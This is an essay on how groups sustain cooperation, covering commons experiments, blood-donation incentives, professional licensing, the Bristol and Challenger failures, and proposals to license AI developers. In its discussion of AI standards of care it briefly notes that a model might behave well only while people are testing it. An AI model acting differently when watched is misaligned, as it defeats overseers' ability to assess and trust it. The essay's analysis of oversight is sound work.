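Experiments can separate cause from effect because the researcher decides who gets which rules. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave eight players 25 tokens each in every round. Players could put tokens into a safe account or into a shared resource that paid less per token the more the group put in. When players could neither talk nor punish one another, groups earned 21 percent of the most they could have made from the resource. Groups that could talk once earned 55 percent, and groups that could talk repeatedly earned 73 percent, though players were free to break their promises.

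Players who could pay a fee to fine one another but could not talk did much worse, earning 37 percent, or 9 percent after subtracting the fees and fines. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt fines did best, earning 93 percent, or 90 percent after subtracting the cost of punishment. Groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, but the low cost suggests that people who have agreed on a rule seldom need to punish each other.

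Paying to punish others needs its own explanation, because the punisher bears the cost and the whole group benefits. In the public goods game described earlier, Fehr and Gächter found that players paid to punish anyway, and punished people more the further they fell below the group's standard. When groups of four kept the same members and could punish one another, more than 80 percent of players gave all their tokens in the final round.

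Players who stay in the same group might punish a free rider in the hope of earning more once that person reforms. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, removed that motive by changing the groups after every round. The players knew that they would never meet the same person twice, as Karl Sigmund (2007) notes. They played six rounds without punishment and six in which they could give up one token to make another player lose three. More than 80 percent punished someone at least once, and contributions rose. Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger at free riders was the immediate cause of the punishment.

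People may not like the idea of punishment at first. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 players chose in each of 30 rounds between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at the start. After each round, all players saw what people in both groups had earned. By the end, more than nine in ten were in the group with punishment, where almost everyone contributed heavily, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing.

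The results were less encouraging in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), for which students in 16 cities played the game. When players could punish one another, those in Boston contributed an average of 18 tokens out of 20, while those in Athens contributed fewer than 6. In some cities low contributors often punished high contributors, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. This was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people disapproved less of tax evasion and fare-dodging.

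The power to punish probably works better when someone can overrule the punisher. The players in these games had nobody to appeal to, but a Valencian farmer who thought a neighbour had accused him out of spite could answer the charge in public on Thursday, before a court of men who knew the canals. Valencia needed this court because medieval farmers were quick to fight over water.

### Where users cannot watch, or have no say

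All of Ostrom's successful cases were fairly small. The largest arrangement in her book had about 15,000 users, and none crossed a national border. In the long-lived cases, people farmed the same plots for decades and expected their grandchildren to inherit them, so a good reputation was worth keeping. She thought Hardin's model was still a fair description of places where many strangers act independently, and cited the collapse of the Antarctic blue whale fishery as an example.

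Users also need to see what is happening to the resource. Groundwater is harder to monitor than cows on a meadow. Around Los Angeles, landowners and cities pumped from shared basins without knowing how much the others took or how much the basins could supply. From 1913 onwards, users of the Raymond Basin took more water than rain and streams could replace, but the city of Pasadena did not go to court until 1937. Litigation allowed a court to appoint an expert to measure the supply and the pumping, and the users of several basins then negotiated limits.

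Trial and error takes time and requires mistakes that people can survive. Ostrom thought it almost impossible to get the rules right at the first attempt. If a village admits too many cows one summer, it can admit fewer the next. Small fines also make sense only if a single offence does little harm. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, one broken dike could have done great damage, and even the guards had a reason to steal water. Instead of relying on mild penalties, every adult man patrolled the dikes each night and watched the other men until the emergency ended.

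Critics have objected that the principles neglect power. Some critics in Cox and colleagues' review accept that users should help make the rules, but warn that powerful locals or outside officials can take over a meeting whose rules look democratic. Ostrom's own evidence partly supports them. In Alicante, another of her Spanish irrigation systems, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, although 63 percent of the farms were smaller than one hectare. She still credited Alicante with meeting the principle that most users can take part in changing the rules. The system lasted for centuries, but that does not show that the smallest farmers thought it fair.

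Governments can also destroy working rules without intending to. When Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, villagers began to strip the woods they had managed, apparently because they felt they had lost control and distrusted the state. The government reversed its policy in 1978 and began returning forest land to the villages, with encouraging results for replanting.

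## Blood donation: whether payment weakens the willingness to give

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued that buying blood discourages people from giving it, much as nationalisation had affected Nepal's villagers. He also argued that a country that buys blood ends up with too little of it, and that the blood it gets is more dangerous. He compared Britain, where donors received a cup of tea, with the United States, where about a third of whole blood came from people who sold it. Roughly another half came from people who were replacing blood that they or their relatives had used, or earning a claim on blood they might need later.

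*Altruism and Commerce* (Singer, 1973) summarises Titmuss's evidence on supply, which came mainly from trends. Donations in England and Wales rose by 31 percent between 1961 and 1967 and kept up with demand. Over the same years, American blood banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less than before. In New York, the share of blood supplied by unpaid community donors fell from 20 percent in 1956 to 1 percent in 1966. Yet the two countries collected about the same amount per head, around three donations a year for every hundred people, according to Solow in *Blood and Thunder*. They differed more in waste. England and Wales threw away 1 or 2 percent of their blood, and the United States probably at least 10 percent.

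The argument that payment made blood less safe was stronger. Reports put hepatitis at 3.6 percent of transfused patients in American hospitals, while no British study found more than 1 percent. Laboratories had no practical test for contaminated blood, so doctors relied on donors to disclose their medical history, and someone who needed the money had a reason to lie. Pooling plasma, the liquid part of blood, increased the risk. If one donor in 100 carries the virus, a pool from 10 donors has about a 10 percent chance of contamination, and a pool from 300 donors about 95 percent. Solow thought Titmuss's wider attack on markets was confused, but he agreed that paid donors must be responsible for the growing risk. After AIDS arrived, *Good Blood, Bad Blood, and the Market* defended Titmuss, noting that more than half of Britain's severe haemophiliacs had caught HIV, almost certainly from imported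 blood products.

Payment can endanger patients by attracting riskier donors, even if it makes no existing donor less generous. The claim that payment crowds out people's willingness to give is separate and harder to prove.

### Arrow's reply: one more option

The economist Kenneth Arrow answered Titmuss in *Gifts and Exchanges* (1972). He argued that a market adds an option without taking one away, since people who want to give blood can still do so when others sell theirs. He found no explanation in Titmuss's book for why a market would make anyone less altruistic.

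The disagreement between the two men can be illustrated with a hypothetical donor who values helping a stranger at 10 and puts the time and discomfort of giving blood at 8, so she gives. On Arrow's view, a payment of 3 adds to the 10, for a total of 13. But if being paid also reduces the value she places on helping to 4, her total is only 7 and she stops giving. A payment of 5 would raise the total to 9, and she would give again. If the blood service later withdraws the payment and her goodwill does not recover, she stops giving, and the service is worse off than if it had never paid her.

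The philosopher Peter Singer tried to supply the missing explanation. One of Titmuss's donors, a machine operator, had written that blood cannot be bought in supermarkets, so people have to come forward themselves. Singer thought she would have been less likely to give if patients could buy it. Arrow had also called altruism a scarce resource that society should not use up recklessly. Singer suspected that altruism instead weakens when people don't use it. He cited experiments in which people were more willing to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just seen someone else do the same.

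Solow doubted that payment had driven volunteers away. Commercial blood banks might have spread because volunteers were already supplying too little. Seattle seems to have had commercial banks too, yet it wasted less than 2 percent of its blood. These are good objections, because two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of payment. Titmuss still won the practical argument, and Healy's *Last Best Gifts* credits Titmuss's book with prompting the United States to reorganise its blood supply around unpaid donors.

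### Seven dollars in Gothenburg

Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, put the claim to a randomised test. They offered 262 Swedish students, none of them current donors, the health examination that people must pass before giving blood. One group got no payment, and another got 50 kronor, or about $7. A third group could either take the 50 kronor or direct it to a children's cancer charity. The percentages who agreed to the examination were:

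| | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43 | 33 | 44 |
| Women | 52 | 30 | 53 |
| Men | about a third | about a third | about a third |

The differences for the whole sample could be due to chance. The fall among women was statistically significant, but it amounts to only about eleven people, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance once the researchers allowed for the students' faculties. They also had not planned to compare men with women. But women in all three faculties showed the same pattern, and the charity option seemed to reverse the fall completely. Of the 26 women who agreed in that group, 20 gave the money to charity.

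### Gifts at blood drives

Larger tests, with real donations, have mostly favoured rewards. In *Will There Be Blood* (2012), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards attracted more donors, and more valuable rewards had a larger effect, without raising the share who were ineligible to give. But a substantial part of the increase came from people who skipped a nearby drive that offered no reward. If a gift card brings 20 extra donors to a drive in one town, and 8 of them would otherwise have given in the next town, the blood supply gains 12 donations. An organiser who counts donors only at the first drive will overestimate the gift card's effect.

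*Rewarding Altruism*, an earlier paper by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim from the same project, reports a result closer to what Titmuss feared. People who received a surprise reward were less likely to give afterwards than people who received none. Because they didn't expect the reward, it can't have persuaded them to make the donation it followed, so this is fairly direct evidence that a reward can reduce some people's goodwill.

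Italy gives employees who donate blood a paid day off, which raised annual donations by 40 percent, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects*. *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) found that donors went on giving more often even after they stopped qualifying for the day off, perhaps because they had got used to donating. In Argentina, *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* (Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues) found that the more valuable economic rewards increased donations, but information, social rewards and cheaper gifts did not.

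*Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013), a review in *Science*, urged health authorities to reconsider their opposition to rewards. Of 19 rewards tested in the field, 18 increased donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test, although *Motivational Factors and Barriers to Voluntary Blood Donation* reports that more comprehensive health checks have since brought donors back.

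Macis, who co-wrote the review, has suggested three reasons why its findings differ from earlier ones. Organisers did not present the rewards as payment, so donors may have seen them as thanks. Donors also did not know that researchers were studying them, so they may have worried less about their image. Organisers usually gave the reward to anyone who turned up, even if they did not give blood, so ineligible donors had little reason to lie.

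The last point answers much of Titmuss's worry about safety, at least for rewards such as T-shirts and gift cards. The review is weaker evidence against his argument about motives, because he was not attacking rewards of that kind. Reviews also disagree. *A fair exchange*, which argues for compensating kidney donors, cites a systematic review that found, on limited evidence, that incentives had no effect on the likelihood of giving blood.

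In a more recent test of cash incentives, researchers in Sweden randomly offered some people money for a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, then tracked their behaviour and attitudes. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (2023) found no harm to later vaccination, trust or moral attitudes. Unlike giving blood, however, getting vaccinated also protects the person who does it, so the payment may have had less altruism to displace.

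### A small fine in Haifa

The best-known evidence for crowding out concerns a fine. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned that much in 30 to 40 minutes. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine without explanation. The average number of late arrivals per centre each week was:

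| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness again rose under the fine, mostly among families that had already been late more often, and rose further when the fine ended.

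Gneezy and Rustichini could not decide between two explanations. The first is that parents may have seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a kindness they should not exploit. The fine then turned her time into a service they could buy, and they kept treating it as one after the fine was removed. The second is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract had not mentioned lateness, so they may have feared that a centre would expel a child whose parents were late too often, but after the fine they knew that the worst they faced was 10 shekels. A completely selfish parent would have reacted to this information in the same way, so the experiment is weaker evidence for crowding out than its fame suggests.

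When researchers later described similar fines to people in online surveys, respondents said the fines would make them late less often. This is some reason for caution about the Haifa result, though perhaps not much, because survey answers like these may not predict behaviour. Blood donors had also told survey researchers that they would like free cholesterol tests.

### Why a payment can backfire

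The Haifa parents may have come to see their lateness differently. Gneezy and Rustichini suspected a similar change in people they had asked to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered no payment for correct answers, while larger payments improved performance. People may try hard for nothing when they think of a task as a favour, but a small payment may lead them to see it as a job and make less effort because the pay is so low.

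Payment can also make a good deed less convincing as a sign of good character. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled this in 2006, assuming that people do good partly to be admired. If donors receive money, an onlooker cannot tell the generous ones from those who wanted the cash, so giving blood earns less admiration. Mellström and Johannesson think this explains the effect of the charity option in Gothenburg. A student who merely disliked profiting from her blood could have taken the 50 kronor and given it away later, but ticking the charity box let her show that she did not want it. The evidence is indirect, since the box may also have changed how she herself saw the act. Nobody in the paid group wrote that the money had put them off, although few people would admit to giving blood for admiration.

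Fines and controls can fail because people take them as a sign of distrust. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one player choose how much to give another, who could first impose a small compulsory minimum. Most players gave less when the other player imposed the minimum, and many said they felt distrusted. In a 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, investors could threaten to fine partners who sent back too little money. Partners sent back the most when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. A change in price cannot explain this, because partners who received no threat faced no fine. Blood drives provide little evidence about distrust, since few donors would be insulted by a gift such as a T-shirt.

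### Hume's knaves and Bowles's reply

In a 1741 essay, the philosopher David Hume advised that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except his private interest. He did not believe most people were like this, but he thought they were less honest in politics than in private life, because a man who serves his own party can count on its approval whatever he does. The checks in a constitution therefore had to work even on people without scruples.

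The economist Samuel Bowles replied, in a 2008 article in *Science* and in *The Moral Economy* (2016), that institutions designed for knaves can produce knaves. Hume's advice is safe if incentives don't change people's other motives, as Arrow assumed about blood. Bowles's example is Boston's fire department, which in 2001 replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The number of firefighters calling in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold. There was no comparison group, but the firefighters plausibly resented being suspected of abusing sick leave.

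Bowles does not want to abolish incentives. He points to Ireland, which introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002 after a publicity campaign about litter. Shoppers cut their use of the bags by more than 90 percent within weeks. Most people accepted the reason for the tax. By contrast, the notice in the Haifa centres said only that some parents had been coming late, and did not mention the teachers who had to wait for them.

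The blood drives and the day-care centres also differed in how much voluntary cooperation an incentive could undermine. Fewer than 10 percent of people in rich countries give blood, so a reward can reach many people who don't already give. In Haifa, parents were collecting their children on time in about 95 percent of cases before the fine, so it could improve the behaviour of very few of them but could change how all the others thought about being late.

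Rewards are therefore most likely to add to goodwill where few people already contribute, and where organisers offer something worth having and present it as thanks. A small payment or fine is riskier where nearly everyone already does the right thing unpaid, because it may replace a motive that was working. The Haifa parents did not go back to their old habits in the four weeks after the fine ended.

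## Doctors and engineers: professional codes and who enforces them

Few patients can tell whether a treatment is the right one, so they have to trust their doctors, much as doctors had to trust blood donors to be honest about their health when laboratories could not test for hepatitis. Most countries deal with this through a bargain. The state reserves medical work for licence holders, who promise in return to be competent and to put patients before themselves. *The Medical Profession and Self-Regulation* (Cruess and Cruess, 2005) describes this as a social contract, in which doctors also receive status, good incomes and the privilege of regulating themselves. Their professional code sets out their obligations under the contract, and a doctor who breaks the code can lose the licence.

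### Why patients need a promise

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, Arrow (1963) explained why an ordinary market works badly for medicine. People who buy bread every week soon learn which baker is good, but a patient may have a severe illness only once, and whether they recover doesn't reliably show how good the treatment was. The doctor also knows far more than the patient, and both know this.

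If patients could buy insurance against a treatment failing, they could pay by results and would not need to trust anybody. Nobody sells such insurance, so patients want some assurance that the doctor is using his knowledge on their behalf, and Arrow argued that this assurance is part of what they are buying. It also limits how doctors can behave, because a doctor who advertised, haggled or recommended operations that he would profit from would look like a salesman and lose his patients' trust. Arrow used the sociologist Talcott Parsons's term "collectivity-orientation" for the concern for others that people expect of a doctor but not of a businessman. He doubted that doctors lived up to this ideal completely, but thought it probably had some effect on them.

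Arrow explained licensing in the same way, as a means of reducing patients' uncertainty about quality. Existing doctors gain when fewer people can enter the profession, but he thought the public would not have supported the restriction merely to make doctors richer. He conceded his fellow economist Reuben Kessel's point that a licence guarantees a doctor's training but not their continued competence as medicine changes.

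### Or a way to raise incomes

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) took nearly the opposite view. He observed that the pressure to license an occupation almost always comes from its own members, and hardly ever from customers they have cheated. Members then usually run the licensing board. The American Medical Association (AMA) approved medical schools, and almost every state licensed only graduates of approved schools. During the Depression, an AMA council wrote to the schools that they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake. Many doctors fled Germany and Austria after 1933, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors to practice in the five years after that date than in the five years before.

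Friedman preferred certification, under which the state tests people and vouches for those who pass, but lets anyone practise. A patient who can't judge a doctor can still look for the certificate. Friedman gave more weight to one argument for licensing, that an incompetent doctor might start an epidemic and harm people who never chose that doctor and so couldn't be helped by a certificate.

Later research partly supports each side. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, which covers 1870 to 2020, found that states licensed occupations earlier when the work could endanger consumers and when practitioners had organised a professional association. *Physicians' Occupational Licensing and the Quantity-Quality Trade-Off* (Atal, Larroucau and colleagues, 2025) studied Chile, where many foreign doctors arrived in a short time. It found that having more doctors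 reduced deaths, but that doctors with lower scores on the licensing exam had worse results. A strict exam therefore protects patients who get to see a doctor, but it can harm others by reducing the number of doctors available.

Outside medicine, the case for licensing looks weaker. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 entries on licensing and quality, covering occupations from midwives to florists. Only five report a positive relationship, and twelve report no effect. The institute campaigns against licensing, so its selection may not be neutral, but it included a study linking early midwife licensing to fewer deaths among mothers.

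The extra income may also do some good, because professionals stand to lose it if they lose their licence. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, found that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed ones. Suppose an engineer earns 110,000 a year with a licence and could earn 100,000 without it. With 20 years left to work, losing the licence would cost her 200,000. If covering up a fault carries a 5 percent chance of losing it, the cover-up has an expected cost of 10,000. If she could earn the same without a licence, the threat of losing it would be little deterrent.

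Friedman disliked doctors' claim that they needed high incomes to stay ethical, and replied that poverty and dishonesty have little to do with each other. The argument about the engineer depends on somebody reporting her and a board taking away her licence. His reply doesn't refute it, because it doesn't depend on poorer people being less honest.

### Reporting a colleague

Doctors see one another's work, so they are well placed to notice a colleague who drinks on duty or has lost his skill. But a doctor who reports him may face retaliation or lose referrals, while the benefit goes mostly to the colleague's future patients. American medical ethics still requires doctors to report such colleagues. Two national surveys asked doctors whether they accepted this duty and, if they had known of such a colleague in the previous three years, whether they had reported him. Eric Campbell and colleagues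 published the first in 2007, and the Commonwealth Fund's *In the Literature* gives the wording of its questions. DesRoches, Rao and colleagues published the second, *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, in 2010.

| | Survey of 2003–04 | Survey of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who replied | 1,662 | 1,891 |
| Accepted the duty to report | 96% agreed | 64% "completely" agreed |
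| Carried it out, among those who knew of such a colleague | 55% had always reported | 67% had reported the most recent case |

Doctors did not necessarily become less committed or more conscientious between the surveys. The researchers reworded the questions, partly because nearly everyone had agreed with some of the old ones. The two surveys' figures for behaviour are also compatible with each other. If doctors have a 67 percent chance of reporting each case, a doctor who has known of one case has a 33 percent chance of having stayed silent, and a doctor who has known of two has a 55 percent chance of having stayed silent at least once. The first survey's figure of 45 percent falls between these two figures.

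The doctors were reporting their own conduct, so the real figures may be worse. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the colleagues were competent, so some of them may have been. An editorial published with the second survey was less critical, according to I.M. Matters (2010). It noted that most doctors accepted the duty and that the profession had other ways of checking competence, such as performance measurement.

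About three-quarters of doctors in hospitals and universities had reported the colleague, compared with 44 percent of those practising alone or with one partner. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know how to report a colleague, or may depend too heavily on other doctors for referrals. Graduates of foreign medical schools also reported less often than graduates of American ones, 45 percent against 73 percent, perhaps because they felt more exposed to retaliation. The most common reason for not reporting, though, was the belief that somebody else was dealing with the problem.

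### Bristol: when the doctors' own controls failed

The belief that someone else was checking also helped a failing heart unit in England stay open. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, children who had open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary died at about twice the rate of those elsewhere in England. A public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy estimated in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies under one had died there between 1991 and 1995 than in a typical unit. The inquiry found that the hospital, the Royal College of Surgeons and the body that funded the unit had each assumed that another was monitoring its quality.

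Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, noticed the deaths and began to collect figures. He had few people to take them to. One of the two surgeons, James Wisheart, was also the hospital's medical director for part of this period. In January 1995 the doctors met to discuss whether the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, should operate on a small boy named Joshua Loveday the next day. Bolsin alone opposed it. The operation went ahead, and Joshua died. Bolsin found that he had little future in British medicine and later moved to Australia.

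In 1998 the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, found both surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, also a doctor, guilty of serious professional misconduct. It struck off Wisheart and the chief executive and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years. The penalties were severe but came years after Bolsin first raised his concerns.

At that time doctors elected most of the GMC's 104 members. Bristol, followed by the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, convinced ministers that doctors should no longer control it. Since 2009 doctors have elected none of its members, and half the members have come from outside the profession. In 2008 the GMC also stopped requiring proof of misconduct beyond reasonable doubt and adopted the lower standard that civil courts use. A separate body can appeal to the courts if a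 penalty is too lenient. Since 2012 doctors have had to show every five years that they are still fit to practise, which partly meets Kessel's objection.

It is harder to say how much safer this made patients. Paul Aylin and colleagues reported in 2004 that deaths among babies having open-heart surgery in Bristol had fallen from 29 percent in the early 1990s to 3 percent, compared with a fall from 12 to 4 percent elsewhere. But most of the GMC's reforms came later, so a new surgeon and close attention to the unit's results probably explain more of the improvement.

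### The engineer's seal, and who can work without one

Engineers' mistakes can kill people other than their clients, but American engineering codes of the early twentieth century mostly stressed loyalty to clients and employers. Since the 1970s, the leading codes have put the public first. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If a manager overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

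The law partly enforces this duty for buildings and bridges. A licensed engineer has to personally seal the plans, and a city will not usually issue a building permit without that seal. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods that held them up had doubled the load on one set of connections, and nobody at the engineering firm had calculated whether the connections could bear it. The engineer who had sealed the drawings argued that he had relied on others to check that detail. Missouri still revoked his licence and that of the project engineer who worked under him.

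The seal also helps an engineer who wants to refuse to sign. She can tell her client that signing would put her licence at risk, and that any other engineer he hires would face the same risk.

By common estimates, only about a fifth of American engineers are licensed. State laws generally exempt people who design products for a manufacturer, on the grounds that the company is responsible for what it sells. Unlicensed engineers may believe in the professional code, but no licensing board can punish them for ignoring it, and their employer can replace them with someone more willing to ignore it.

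### Challenger: the engineers overruled

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle, urged NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Temperatures were forecast to be below freezing, and the engineers feared the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. NASA's managers objected. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk in private, and one of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The vice-president changed his mind, and the company recommended a launch. Its senior representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

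Engineers had been recording damage to the space shuttle's O-rings for years. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* how each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until people who wanted a delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 38 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did.

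The presidential commission that investigated the accident found in the flight records that O-rings had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. Nobody had made this comparison on the night before the launch, so the engineers argued from a handful of damaged joints and could not say exactly how cold was too cold.

Barkett and colleagues stress that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. If so, a bigger penalty might not have changed their minds, because penalties deter people who know they are taking a forbidden risk. Requiring the seal of an engineer responsible for the joint might have done more, because Thiokol's managers could not then have settled the matter among themselves. They might still have found an engineer to sign, particularly one whose job depended on them.

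### Computing: a code without a licence

Software developers also have a code, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested whether it affects decisions. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios about ethical problems at work, and told some to consider the ACM code. Those participants' answers did not differ detectably from a control group's. The study tested a single reading of a code, with hypothetical choices and no penalties, so it is weak evidence about codes that a board enforces. But the result is consistent with the surveys of doctors, nearly all of whom already knew and accepted their duty.

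The ACM can expel a member, but a developer does not need to belong to it to get a job. American licensing boards introduced an examination for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people took it across five sittings, and the boards dropped it in 2019. The industrial exemption probably explains much of the low turnout, since few employers had reason to ask for the licence.

### Licences and codes for AI researchers

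The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposed a stronger version for AI in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and their profession would write technical standards and discipline its own members. Sharma wants engineers, rather than companies, to control design. If every qualified engineer risked losing their licence for the same work, a company could not get round one engineer's refusal by giving the work to another.

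Friedman's objections are fairly strong here. Only a few companies employ people who know how to build the most capable models, so their staff would probably dominate the licensing board and could hinder new competitors. A licence might also shut out independent researchers, who are often the ones looking for faults. And a company could move the work to a country that doesn't require a licence. An oath on its own would avoid these problems, but the ACM experiment gives little reason to expect an oath to achieve much.

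Another proposal would regulate research claims rather than researchers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out eight principles for documenting and checking claims about safety. Journals, funders and laboratories could use them to score papers. In a pilot study of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the result suggests that AI safety research lacks the independent checking that medicine has had to build up gradually. Navaie acknowledges that a laboratory adopting the principles alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoid, and so treats adoption as a coordination problem.

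Neither approach would necessarily have stopped what happened at NASA. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting similarly by treating each release without a disaster as evidence that the next one is safe, and that this can happen even when companies follow all their own procedures. Besides outside oversight, they recommend that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing and send them to someone who isn't responsible for the release date. That would have helped the Thiokol engineers, whose objection went no further than the managers who overruled it. The comparison with AI is less well supported than the history, because nobody yet knows which of today's accepted risks will turn out to matter.

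### What AI work lacks

AI researchers do not need a licence to practise, so they cannot lose one for carelessness. A company can dismiss a careless researcher, but another company can hire them the following week. The bigger danger is usually that a researcher is more careful than the employer wants, and in that case only the employer can impose a penalty. Whistleblower laws can soften that penalty, but they do not give the researcher any say over a release.

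Researchers also don't have clients the way doctors do. A patient knows who treated her and can complain to the GMC, as the Bristol parents did. People harmed by an AI system may never learn who built it or what went wrong. Engineers addressed this problem by naming the public as the party they must protect, and AI researchers could easily copy that wording. But the duty works in construction because a city official asks for the engineer's seal before building starts.

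The lack of an agreed standard of care, meaning the level of caution expected of a competent practitioner, may be the hardest to fix. Missouri could discipline the Hyatt engineers because building codes specified what load the connections had to carry. In aviation, designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie thinks no such figure would make sense for AI at present, since there are no reliable failure rates to base it on, and a model might behave well only while people are testing it. A licensing board would therefore struggle to tell a negligent release from a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

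A narrower licence could avoid some of these problems. The law could require a licence only for the few people at each frontier AI company who approve a model's release, and make them sign off on the evidence that the model is safe. The licensing board would have no equivalent of a building code to judge them by, but it could still punish anyone who hid a failed test or signed without reading the results.

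## Scientists who held back dangerous research

Most scientists work without a licence and compete for credit. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that science rewards its members with recognition, which goes to whoever announces a discovery first. This priority rule encourages scientists to publish quickly, because an unpublished finding brings no recognition. It also discourages them from holding back dangerous results, since a rival may publish the same thing a month later and take the credit, leaving the world no safer.

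Suppose a laboratory values the credit for a discovery at 100, and its members would give up 20 to keep the result out of the wrong hands. They will wait to publish only if they think a rival has less than a 20 percent chance of publishing first. If a journal records the date on which their paper arrived and promises to print it later, they can prove they were first even if a rival publishes in the meantime, and perhaps lose only 30 of the 100. They would then wait even if they thought the rival had a 60 percent chance of publishing first. Funders can also change the calculation by paying only for work that follows the rules.

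Delayed publication with a recorded date has preserved scientists' credit for a discovery at least once. In January and March 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent two papers on a new element, later named plutonium, to the journal *Physical Review*, which printed them in April 1946. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), Seaborg and his co-author Edwin McMillan still shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

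### Fission: a failed pact in 1939 and a working one in 1940

The wartime practice of holding back such papers owed much to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on letters and interviews, traces his campaign to the mid-1930s, when he suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists responded coolly. Szilard had patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction to control its use, but they suspected that he wanted money.

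In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" By mid-March both men had found that splitting uranium did release neutrons. They sent their papers to *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait.

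The plan now depended on Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the only other group doing such experiments. His group had just reported that fission releases neutrons, but not how many, and the number would determine whether a chain reaction was likely. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French to propose that laboratories send papers to journals as usual, but that the journals not print them until publication was clearly safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts.

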